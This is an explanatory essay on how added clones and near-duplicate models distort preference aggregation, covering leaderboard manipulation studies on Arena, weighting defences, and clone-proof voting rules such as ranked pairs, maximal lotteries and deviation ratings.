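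Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and votes, no developer can gain more than a small amount by doing anything other than submitting one copy of each distinct model. This holds whatever rankings the developers submit, and the platform doesn't need to detect copies. The limit on the gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves it. In the simulations, the average gain from adding a copy was close to zero, though some models rose by up to about two places because of the new opponent.

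If developers rank their models correctly, the largest error in any score cannot increase. In simulations, the final rankings were also closer to the truth. This advantage disappeared only when developers ordered about as many pairs wrongly as there were models.

However, developers may have a reason to misreport which of their models is better. Suppose a developer's closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model, but only the open-weight model could lead its category. If the developer ranks the closed model first, an unluckily low score for the closed model will also lower the open-weight model's score. Ranking the open-weight model first avoids this. Correcting scores separately on each leaderboard removes the incentive, but the same two models could then appear in a different order on different leaderboards.

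False rankings could also do lasting damage, because the basic method enforces them no matter how many votes come in. Hays and colleagues therefore propose a variant that ignores the developer's ranking of two models once the models' confidence intervals no longer overlap.

A harder problem is that the proofs assume all the models arrive together, while a live leaderboard adds them over time. A developer could submit a copy, see its score, and then submit a new copy ranked above it, repeating this until one scores well by chance. The guarantee also assumes that one set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all the votes, which excludes the Borda effect by assumption.

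### A changed set of opponents

Suppose B narrowly beats A on an arena, and A's developer adds C, a weaker version of A. Each pair gets 100 votes:

| | Votes over A | Votes over B | Votes over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 48 | 60 | 108 |
| B | 52 | – | 55 | 107 |
| C | 40 | 45 | – | 85 |

B comes first without C, but by the lead-change formula, A comes first once C is added. C shares A's strengths, so it does better against B than its overall quality suggests. If a single set of Bradley–Terry scores explained the votes, B would beat C about 62% of the time and stay ahead. If the win rates in this example are users' real preferences, collecting more votes won't return B to first place.

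Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, looked for ways to raise a model's rank by submitting other models, using a public dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model they wanted to promote, they searched for the best model to copy, added as many as ten copies of it, and refitted the scores. They assumed each copy would repeat the original's past results against every opponent.

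Adding ten copies of the most favourable model typically raised another model by one to seven places, with an average gain of 2.7. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to fourth, but models that started near 19th moved much less. Models tended to gain most when many rivals were just ahead of them.

These figures probably overstate the effect of real copies. The 55 models form 1,485 pairs, so the average pair had only about 70 votes. Suppose A and B would each beat C half the time in the long run, but A happened to win 12 of its 20 votes against C and B won only 8 of 20. Ten copies of C with the same results would increase A's lucky four-vote lead over B to 44 votes. Ten real copies would get new votes and, on average, add nothing to that four-vote lead.

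The search makes this worse because it picks the model with the most favourable past results, even if they were due to luck. A fairer test would choose the model using half the votes and draw the copies' results from the other half.

Fleisig and colleagues found that a larger dataset gave no protection against manipulation if the copies' votes grew in proportion. But they enlarged the dataset by resampling the same votes, which preserves chance results along with real preferences. They expect it would take more manipulation to change ranks on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes. For ethical reasons, they did not test the manipulation on a live leaderboard.

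### Do model families already affect the ranking?

Fleisig and colleagues also tested the real data, without inventing votes, by removing one family of models at a time and checking whether the remaining models changed rank. For each model, the most influential families changed its rank by one to four places, up or down. Having other Claude models, from Anthropic, in the data raised Claude 3 Sonnet by two places, and having other Gemma models, from Google, raised one version of Gemma by two places.

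Removing a family also removes many votes, which alone can change the order. For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of votes at random. The loss of votes explained some of the movement, but the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families raised some models by more than random removals could.

They then removed one model at a time. For 38% of models, at least one removal had a larger effect than all five random removals it was compared with. This is a weak test, because without ties a removal has a one-in-six chance of beating all five by luck, and the researchers tried many removals for each model. The results give some evidence that families already change real rankings by a few places, but no evidence that any developer intended this.

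The platform also changes the set of opponents when it retires models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models included only 47.

### Giving less weight to weaker models

The simplest defence that Fleisig and colleagues propose is to stop developers from submitting many similar models at once. They also tested a change to the scoring, inspired by Nauru's points of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. They first rank the models by their head-to-head results and then give the model in place r the weight

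w = (1 − β) + β/r.

Wins by higher-placed models then count for more. When β is 0, all models have the same weight. When β is 0.75, the top model has a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of about 0.33. The table shows what ten well-chosen copies could still achieve:

| β | Average gain in places | Largest gain in places | Agreement with the usual order (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 1 |
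| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a β of 0.75, which almost halves the largest gain but slightly increases the average. A β of 0.5 reduces both, but the average only barely. So the weights mainly prevent extreme jumps and would hardly hinder a developer who wants to climb two or three places. The test also uses copies that repeat past results, so it doesn't show how well the weights would work against real copies.

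### Evidence from real leaderboards

The studies differ in how much they observed and how much they simulated:

| Source of the gain | Observed in real votes | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the best private result | 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard | About 11 points (LMArena) or 50 to 100 points (Singh and colleagues) |
| Extra chances | Two identical copies scoring 17 points apart | About eight places from one copy, for some models |
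| Changed opponents | Shifts of one to four places when a family is removed | Up to 15 places from ten copies |

None of these studies documents a developer raising a model's rank by submitting other models. Meta's case comes closest, but Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' final scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

Meta's leaderboard entry, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters, caused a separate dispute in April 2025. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer and announced that it was updating its own policies.

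### What Arena's rules allow

Arena's policy in October 2026 still lets developers test several private variants, "subject to our system's constraints" but with no fixed limit on the number. Arena shares the results privately, and the developer can withdraw a variant during testing. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every private score and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. The rules are stricter for models that are already public. Once testing starts, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.

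If a developer tests a model privately and then releases it, Arena marks its score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates this label to September 2025. In its earlier reply to the critics, LMArena planned to require 2,000 new votes whenever a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. The current policy gives no number. Developers who put a model on Arena before its general release must also confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release.

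Arena now lists only "first-party" models, a restriction missing from the April 30, 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. This should make it harder for a developer to enter a copy of someone else's open-weight model, which it might want to do after a search like the one in *Leaderboard Hacking*. A developer can still submit weaker versions of its own models.

Many leaderboard entries are closely related models, listed for ordinary reasons. In July 2026, for example, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text leaderboard twice, at the "high" and "max" effort settings. Users may want to compare the settings, but each one is also a separate opponent for every other model. Arena may retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, which limits the number of related models in new battles. The policy doesn't limit how many models a developer can list.

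The rank spread shows when a model's place may be due to chance in the votes, but not when it may be due to the choice of opponents, because the confidence intervals measure only the uncertainty in votes on the models that Arena included.

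## Which ways of combining preferences avoid the problem, and at what cost?

Most remedies protect against only some kinds of added alternative. The ones that protect against all kinds make the result depend on something else, such as a grading scale.

| Remedy | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs: accept majorities from largest to smallest | The result, against exact clones; a Condorcet winner, against every loser | Needs a result for every pair and ignores how strongly each voter feels |
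| Instant runoff: eliminate the alternative with the fewest first places | The result, against exact clones | Moving up on a ballot can hurt an alternative |
| Composition-consistent rules: choose a group of clones, then a member | The result and the choice among the clones | A full ranking cannot always treat voters equally |
| Maximal lotteries: choose at random, with odds that no other lottery beats | The odds, against exact clones | No fixed winner when majorities form a cycle |
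| Uniqueness weights: give crowded responses less weight | Rewards, against near-duplicates | Depends on a measure of similarity |
| Absolute scores: grade each alternative on its own | The order, against any addition | Needs a common scale |
| Fixed reference opponents: compare everything with the same few rivals | The order, against any addition | Depends on which rivals somebody picked |
| Game-theoretic ratings: test each model against a demanding mix of rivals or tasks | Ratings, against exact copies | Can leave clearly different models tied |
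| Developers rank their own models in advance | Scores, against lucky copies | Does not correct for changed opponents |
| Pluralistic leaderboards: put large groups' favourites near the top | Large groups of users | Needs many comparisons per user and gives no guarantee about clones |

### Ranked pairs and other clone-proof rules

Tideman also proposed a rule called ranked pairs in his 1987 paper on clones. The rule accepts head-to-head results in order from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The accepted results form a ranking.

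In the seven-ballot example where adding X reverses the whole Borda order, three voters rank C-B-A-X, two rank B-A-X-C and two rank A-X-C-B. X is a clone of A because it is next to A on every ballot.

| Result | Votes | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A over X | 7 to 0 | Accept |
| C over B | 5 to 2 | Accept |
| B over A | 5 to 2 | Accept |
| B over X | 5 to 2 | Accept |
| A over C | 4 to 3 | Skip, because C is already above B and B above A |
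| X over C | 4 to 3 | Skip, because C is already above B and B above X |

The ranking is C, B, A, X. Removing X leaves only the three results among A, B and C, which the rule treats the same way, so C still wins. Under the Borda count, adding X changes the winner from C to A.

If B withdraws instead of X, A beats C by 4 to 3 and becomes the winner, even though B was losing. B isn't a clone of anything here, so independence of clones doesn't cover its withdrawal.

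The protection is much stronger when there is a Condorcet winner. Ranked pairs always elects that alternative, which still beats all the others left if any loser drops out. A newcomer can change the outcome only by beating the Condorcet winner head to head. In the five-voter example, A therefore wins with or without C.

Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, sort the common rules by how they treat clones. Instant runoff and the Schulze rule pass Tideman's test. Schulze compares chains of pairwise victories and measures each chain's strength by its smallest margin. On the seven ballots, C beats B and B beats A, each by three votes, while no chain from A to C is stronger than one vote, so Schulze also elects C. Plurality fails the test, and so does Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots.

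*On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, by Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, shows that no positional rule is independent of clones unless it gives all places the same points. The paper also considers rules that repeatedly eliminate the alternative with the lowest positional score. Under mild conditions, instant runoff is the only one of these that is independent of clones. Baldwin's rule, which eliminates the alternative with the lowest Borda score each time, elects a Condorcet winner when there is one but is not independent of clones. The drawback of instant runoff, shared by all these elimination rules, is that an alternative can lose because some voters ranked it higher.

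Whether ranked pairs is independent of clones depends on how it handles ties. Tideman's original version declared every candidate a winner who could win under some way of breaking ties, and it is not independent of clones. Thomas Zavist and Tideman fixed this in 1989 by using one voter's ballot to break ties, but this gives that voter extra power. Using each voter's ballot in turn to break the ties, and declaring all the resulting winners tied, treats voters equally and keeps the rule independent of clones.

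### Choosing the right clone

A clone-proof rule can pick the right group and the wrong member. Berker and colleagues give an example with 12 voters and two clones, here called A1 and A2:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A1 | A2 | B | C |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A2 | A1 |
| 3 | C | A2 | A1 | B |

Instant runoff eliminates A2 first, then C, and A1 beats B by 8 to 4, even though nine of the 12 voters prefer A2 to A1. If the party had run only A2, it would have won with its more popular candidate.

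Independence of clones allows the choice within a group of clones to change, but composition consistency, a stricter condition, does not. It requires a rule to give the same result as a two-stage vote, in which the rule first chooses among the groups, treating each as one alternative, and then chooses among the members of the winning group. Instant runoff and Schulze both fail this condition. Ranked pairs passes if one fixed voter breaks ties, but fails if all the voters take turns breaking them.

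No rule that produces a full ranking can be composition-consistent and treat all voters equally. Two ballots, A-B-C and C-B-A, show why. Every pair is tied, so the rule must allow both orders of each pair. A and B can be counted as clones, and so can B and C. With A and B as clones, C can come first or last but not between them, so B-A-C must be one of the tied rankings. But B-A-C is excluded when B and C are the clones, because A can't come between them, so the rule cannot satisfy both groupings.

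The problem is easier to avoid when choosing winners. Berker and colleagues show how to make any rule that treats alternatives equally composition-consistent, by arranging the clones in a tree and applying the rule at each branch. With the Borda count on the seven ballots, their method first groups A with X and then elects C. But the method doesn't change the result when there are no exact clones. If one of the C-B-A-X voters switches to C-A-B-X, B separates A from X on that ballot, so A and X are no longer grouped. Adding X then changes the winner from C to A.

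These rules also change a candidate's reasons for running. Berker and colleagues get around Dutta and colleagues' theorem on withdrawing candidates by assuming that each candidate prefers winners with whom they share a smaller group of clones. Under a clone-proof rule, running is then at least as good as withdrawing, whatever the other candidates do. With a composition-consistent rule, the organisers can wait until a group has won before asking its members whether they want to run, which makes it much easier for candidates to see that running is safe.

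### Clones that are only nearly exact

Exact clones are rare when many people vote, which limits the usefulness of the guarantees because they can fail as soon as a few voters rank something between the clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures how close two alternatives are to being clones by the share of voters who rank something between them. Suppose 50 voters rank A-B-C, 50 rank C-B-A and one ranks A-C-B. B and C are exact clones, and only one voter in 101 separates A from B. If A wins and then withdraws, its near-clone B should win instead, but C beats B by 51 to 50. If B or C wins and then withdraws, the other should win instead, but A beats each of them by 51 to 50. Every rule that follows the majority when two alternatives remain therefore fails to extend the guarantee to near-clones, however small the share of voters who separate them.

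Delemazure also tries a weaker condition, under which only one of the two near-clones has to be safe to remove. Instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze all fail this condition too when there are four or more alternatives.

The problem is milder on real ballots. Delemazure tested the rules on 1,070 Scottish elections and on 2,581 groups in which five people ranked four AI-written summaries of their views. No Scottish election contained exact clones, but 36.5% of the groups did, about twice the rate for random ballots. Near-clones in the table are pairs that some voters, but no more than 20%, separate.

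| Rule | Scottish: near-clones safe to remove | Scottish: no loser changes the result | AI statements: near-clones safe to remove | AI statements: no loser changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 94% | 93% | 85% | 90% |
| Ranked pairs | 94% | 98% | 83% | 95% |
| Borda | 84% | 84% | 71% | 78% |
| Plurality | 84% | 68% | 73% | 74% |

Clone-proof rules do better in every column, so their guarantee for exact clones seems to be a fair guide to how they handle near-clones. The Scottish figures use only ballots that ranked every candidate, so they may not represent voters who ranked only two or three.

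### Maximal lotteries

When majority preferences form a cycle, every alternative in the cycle loses to another one. A maximal lottery draws the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average.

The probabilities come from a zero-sum game between two players. Each names an alternative without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose alternative wins head to head receives the margin of victory from the other. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for naming each alternative that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

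On the seven ballots, the maximal lottery chooses A with probability 3/7, B with 1/7 and C with 3/7. The table shows each row's margin against each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | +1 | +7 |
| B | +3 | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| C | −1 | +3 | 0 | −1 |
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

Against A, for example, the lottery draws B one time in seven and gains 3 points, and draws C three times in seven and loses 1 point, so it breaks even. It also breaks even against B and C and beats X, so X gets no probability and removing it doesn't change the odds.

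A maximal lottery gives all the probability to a Condorcet winner if there is one, even if that alternative wins every contest by only 51% to 49%. It is therefore less of a compromise than its randomness suggests.

Halpern and colleagues note that exact clones don't affect the lottery but that approximate clones can, however close they are. If people slightly prefer a paraphrase to the original, all the original's probability can move to the paraphrase. That may not matter to a reader, but a near-clone can also make a different answer more likely to win. Suppose 101 voters prefer A to B by 51 to 50, so A is certain to win. Then a near-copy of A is added that beats A by 51 to 50 but loses to B by 51 to 50, because one voter ranks B between the two versions. The three alternatives now form a cycle with equal margins, and B's chance of winning rises from zero to a third.

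### Training towards a lottery

A language model already samples its answers at random, so it can learn a lottery directly. Nash learning from human feedback trains it to produce answers that people prefer to those of any rival model at least half the time. The method uses predicted preferences between pairs of answers, without reducing them to one reward per answer. In practice, developers approach this target through self-play, training the model against answers from its own earlier or current versions.

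Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates a maximal lottery. In the five-voter example, it would ideally train the model to answer A every time, with or without C. Where the majorities cycle, the model should keep giving several answers, whereas reward-based training would tend to settle on whichever answer happened to score slightly higher.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning. The result is no longer an exact maximal lottery, and an answer that the starting model almost never gives may remain rare even if most people prefer it.

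### How much satisfaction can a rule lose?

A clone-proof rule can still choose an outcome that leaves people unhappy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use distortion to measure how far a rule can fall short of the best possible result. Distortion is the highest average utility any choice could achieve divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means the rule could deliver only a fifth of the achievable average utility.

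They assume that each user's utility for an alternative lies between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). Each user therefore follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own, with the same η, which sets how reliably people pick what they like better. The results below also assume unlimited comparisons and alternatives drawn independently for each pair. Let

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

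Maximal lotteries have a distortion of exactly D. The Borda count's is larger than D and at most D².

| η | Chance of picking an alternative worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lotteries | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large η, Borda's distortion is at least about η, which is twice that of maximal lotteries. Borda's exact distortion is unknown. Neither bound grows with the number of alternatives, so adding alternatives cannot make the worst case worse.

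If each user makes one comparison and there are many alternatives, no rule can guarantee better than D. Suppose η is 5 and about 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from every other alternative, while the rest get 0 from A and 0.01 from each of the others. A then wins half its comparisons against each rival, and the rivals tie with one another. The data therefore can't distinguish A from its rivals, although its average utility is 2.5 times as high. The few users who value A almost always choose it over a rival, but they can't choose it more than 100% of the time, so the votes understate how much they value it.

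The proof of the upper bounds encloses the curve σ between two straight lines, which convert win rates into limits on average utility. D is the ratio of the lines' slopes. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against the best alternative, so the proof needs to apply these limits only once. A direct comparison with the best alternative may not have decided the Borda winner, so the proof compares both with the average opponent and loses a factor of D each time.

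The gap between the methods becomes much wider when training must stay close to a starting model. Suppose η is 10 and 999 users in 1,000 value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while the remaining user values only B, at 1. If C makes up 99.9% of the draws, B gets a higher reward than A because that one user gives it more wins against C. If the starting model almost never writes C, the choice is between A and B, and training favours B, even though its average utility is a hundredth of A's. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with η in this setting, whereas that of Nash learning stays at D.

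Gölz and colleagues point out that enough copies of C cause this failure even when every response is equally likely to appear. In this example, 1,998 copies would suffice. The failure does require a large mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward-based training can do when the two match.

The bounds also apply to leaderboards that fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes. In theory, the top model on such a leaderboard could serve the average user far worse than another model on the list. But the bounds describe the worst case over all populations and don't show how large the loss is on Arena. They also depend on adding up different people's utilities, which Arrow thought meaningless.

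### Grading alternatives separately

Adding an alternative can't change the order of the others under absolute scores, such as HELM's mean scores, as long as each alternative's grade depends on that alternative alone. The drawback is that someone has to decide how much a point on each scale counts. Suppose model A scores 80% on an exam and 6 out of 10 for conversation, while B scores 72% and 7. B comes first if one conversation point counts as much as 11 percentage points, as in HELM Capabilities, but A comes first if it counts as much as five. Rescaling each task to run from the worst model on the list to the best would avoid that choice, but the scores would then depend on which models are on the list.

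Another option is to compare every alternative with the same fixed panel of opponents and rank by win rate. New entrants don't join the panel, so they can't change anyone else's score, but whoever picks the panel can. In the five-voter example, B beats C on all five ballots and A beats C on three. A platform that used C as its only opponent would rank B above A, although most voters prefer A to B.

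A larger and more varied panel of opponents makes this kind of bias harder to produce, but any panel eventually becomes too weak to separate new models, because their win rates all approach 100%. The platform must then choose stronger opponents, which can reorder models that have not changed. Keeping the panel fixed for a stated period and publishing it in advance would at least stop developers from altering it with their own submissions.

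### Ratings from games

Nash averaging, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the idea behind maximal lotteries to rate AI systems. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a game in which one player picks a model and the other picks a rival model or a task. Each model's rating is its average result against the other player's equilibrium mix. If several mixes qualify, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Copying a model or a task changes no rating, so evaluators can include every model and task without removing duplicates.

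On the seven ballots, with margins as payoffs, A, B and C all get a rating of 0 and X gets −3, because the equilibrium mix beats only X. Removing X does not change the other ratings. But the ratings no longer separate the three leaders, and they can also hide differences among lower-ranked alternatives. In the five-voter example, the equilibrium always picks A. B and C each lose to A by one vote, so both get −1, even though every voter prefers B to C.

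Nash averaging also works only for two players with opposed interests. Marris and colleagues argue that an arena has three players, the two competing models and the prompt, because a prompt can be valuable for telling models apart. Their deviation ratings extend clone invariance to any number of players, whether or not the players' interests conflict.

The method imagines a mediator who draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from some probability distribution. For each model, it calculates how much a player would gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always picking that model. If nobody can gain by doing this, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

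1. Find the distribution that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible.
2. Record the gains that cannot go any lower as the ratings of those choices.
3. Hold them fixed and repeat the search for the remaining choices, until everything has a rating.

The best possible rating is 0, and worse choices get negative ratings. Each step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Every game has exactly one set of deviation ratings, and a model that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating.

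Marris and colleagues consider a practical attack in which somebody floods an arena with prompts that suit one model. Exact copies of a prompt would not affect deviation ratings, but their proof doesn't cover similar prompts, which a determined developer would probably use. The ratings are also harder to explain than a win rate, and users may care more about typical prompts than about those to which an equilibrium gives the most weight.

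### Leaderboards for groups with different tastes

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, address another consequence of merging everyone's votes. If 60% of users rank six models A-B-C-D-E-F and 40% rank them in the opposite order, a Bradley–Terry leaderboard lists them from A to F, so someone who tries only the top three misses the three models that the 40% rank highest.

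The proposed remedy is local stability, which requires that, for every k, at most 1/k of users prefer some model outside the top k to every model inside it. The example ranking fails at k = 3 because 40% of users prefer F to A, B and C, which is above the limit of one third. Moving F into the top three fixes this.

Pairwise totals are not enough to detect the problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with the same head-to-head results, in which everybody's favourite is A, B or C. Distinguishing the two populations requires several comparisons from the same person. Their method for choosing a top k needs a number of comparisons per user roughly proportional to k, and the platform must choose each pair based on earlier answers. Arena did not collect its existing votes this way.

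The proven guarantee is loose. It allows up to about 16/k of users to prefer an outside model to every model in a chosen set of k, which is no restriction for a top ten. For a full ranking, the best version of the bound is four times looser. Results were more encouraging when Haghtalab and colleagues ranked 20 leading models for simulated users whose tastes clustered around Arena's 20 largest prompt categories. The Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability at the top four and top five when tastes within each cluster were very similar. Both new ranking methods satisfied it at every length.

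Local stability protects groups of users, but a new model can still change the order of two others. It does remove one reason to submit inferior copies, because if everyone prefers the original to its copy, nobody can object to a top k that includes the original but not the copy.

### What the Borda count still does well

Unlike the Borda count, ranked pairs requires a rule for which majority to set aside when majority preferences form a cycle. On the seven ballots, it elects C even though four of the seven voters prefer A to C. It sets that majority aside because it is the smallest, a convention that A's supporters could fairly question. Cycles are unusual in large elections, though. Delemazure notes that most have a Condorcet winner, and in those elections ranked pairs doesn't need to set aside any majority to choose the winner.

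A more serious complaint is that head-to-head rules discard evidence about strength of feeling. Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries do use the size of each majority, but a voter who barely prefers A to B counts as much as one who finds B far better. Maskin's defence of the Borda count rests on that difference. Here are two sets of utilities that both produce the ballots in the five-voter example:

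| | Three voters: A, B, C | Two voters: A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority cares more | 1, 0.9, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Majority cares more | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

When the minority cares more, adding C makes the Borda count choose the better option, while ranked pairs does not choose it. When the majority cares more, adding C makes the Borda count choose the worse option. By Maskin's argument, the first case should be more common as long as nobody has chosen the list of alternatives strategically.

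The Borda count also needs less data. Measuring a win rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 comparisons. With 20 alternatives there are 190 pairs, so measuring every pair to that precision takes about 73,000 comparisons. Borda scores require only each alternative's average win rate against random opponents. Each comparison counts toward two of these averages, so about 3,850 comparisons are enough. Adaptive methods can reduce the difference by using most comparisons on close or important pairs.

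The public Arena dataset covers 55 models, with about 70 votes per pair. At that sample size, the win rate between two models has a standard error of about six percentage points, so many apparent majorities could be due to chance. A model's average win rate against all 54 rivals is based on nearly 3,800 votes, so its standard error is below one point.
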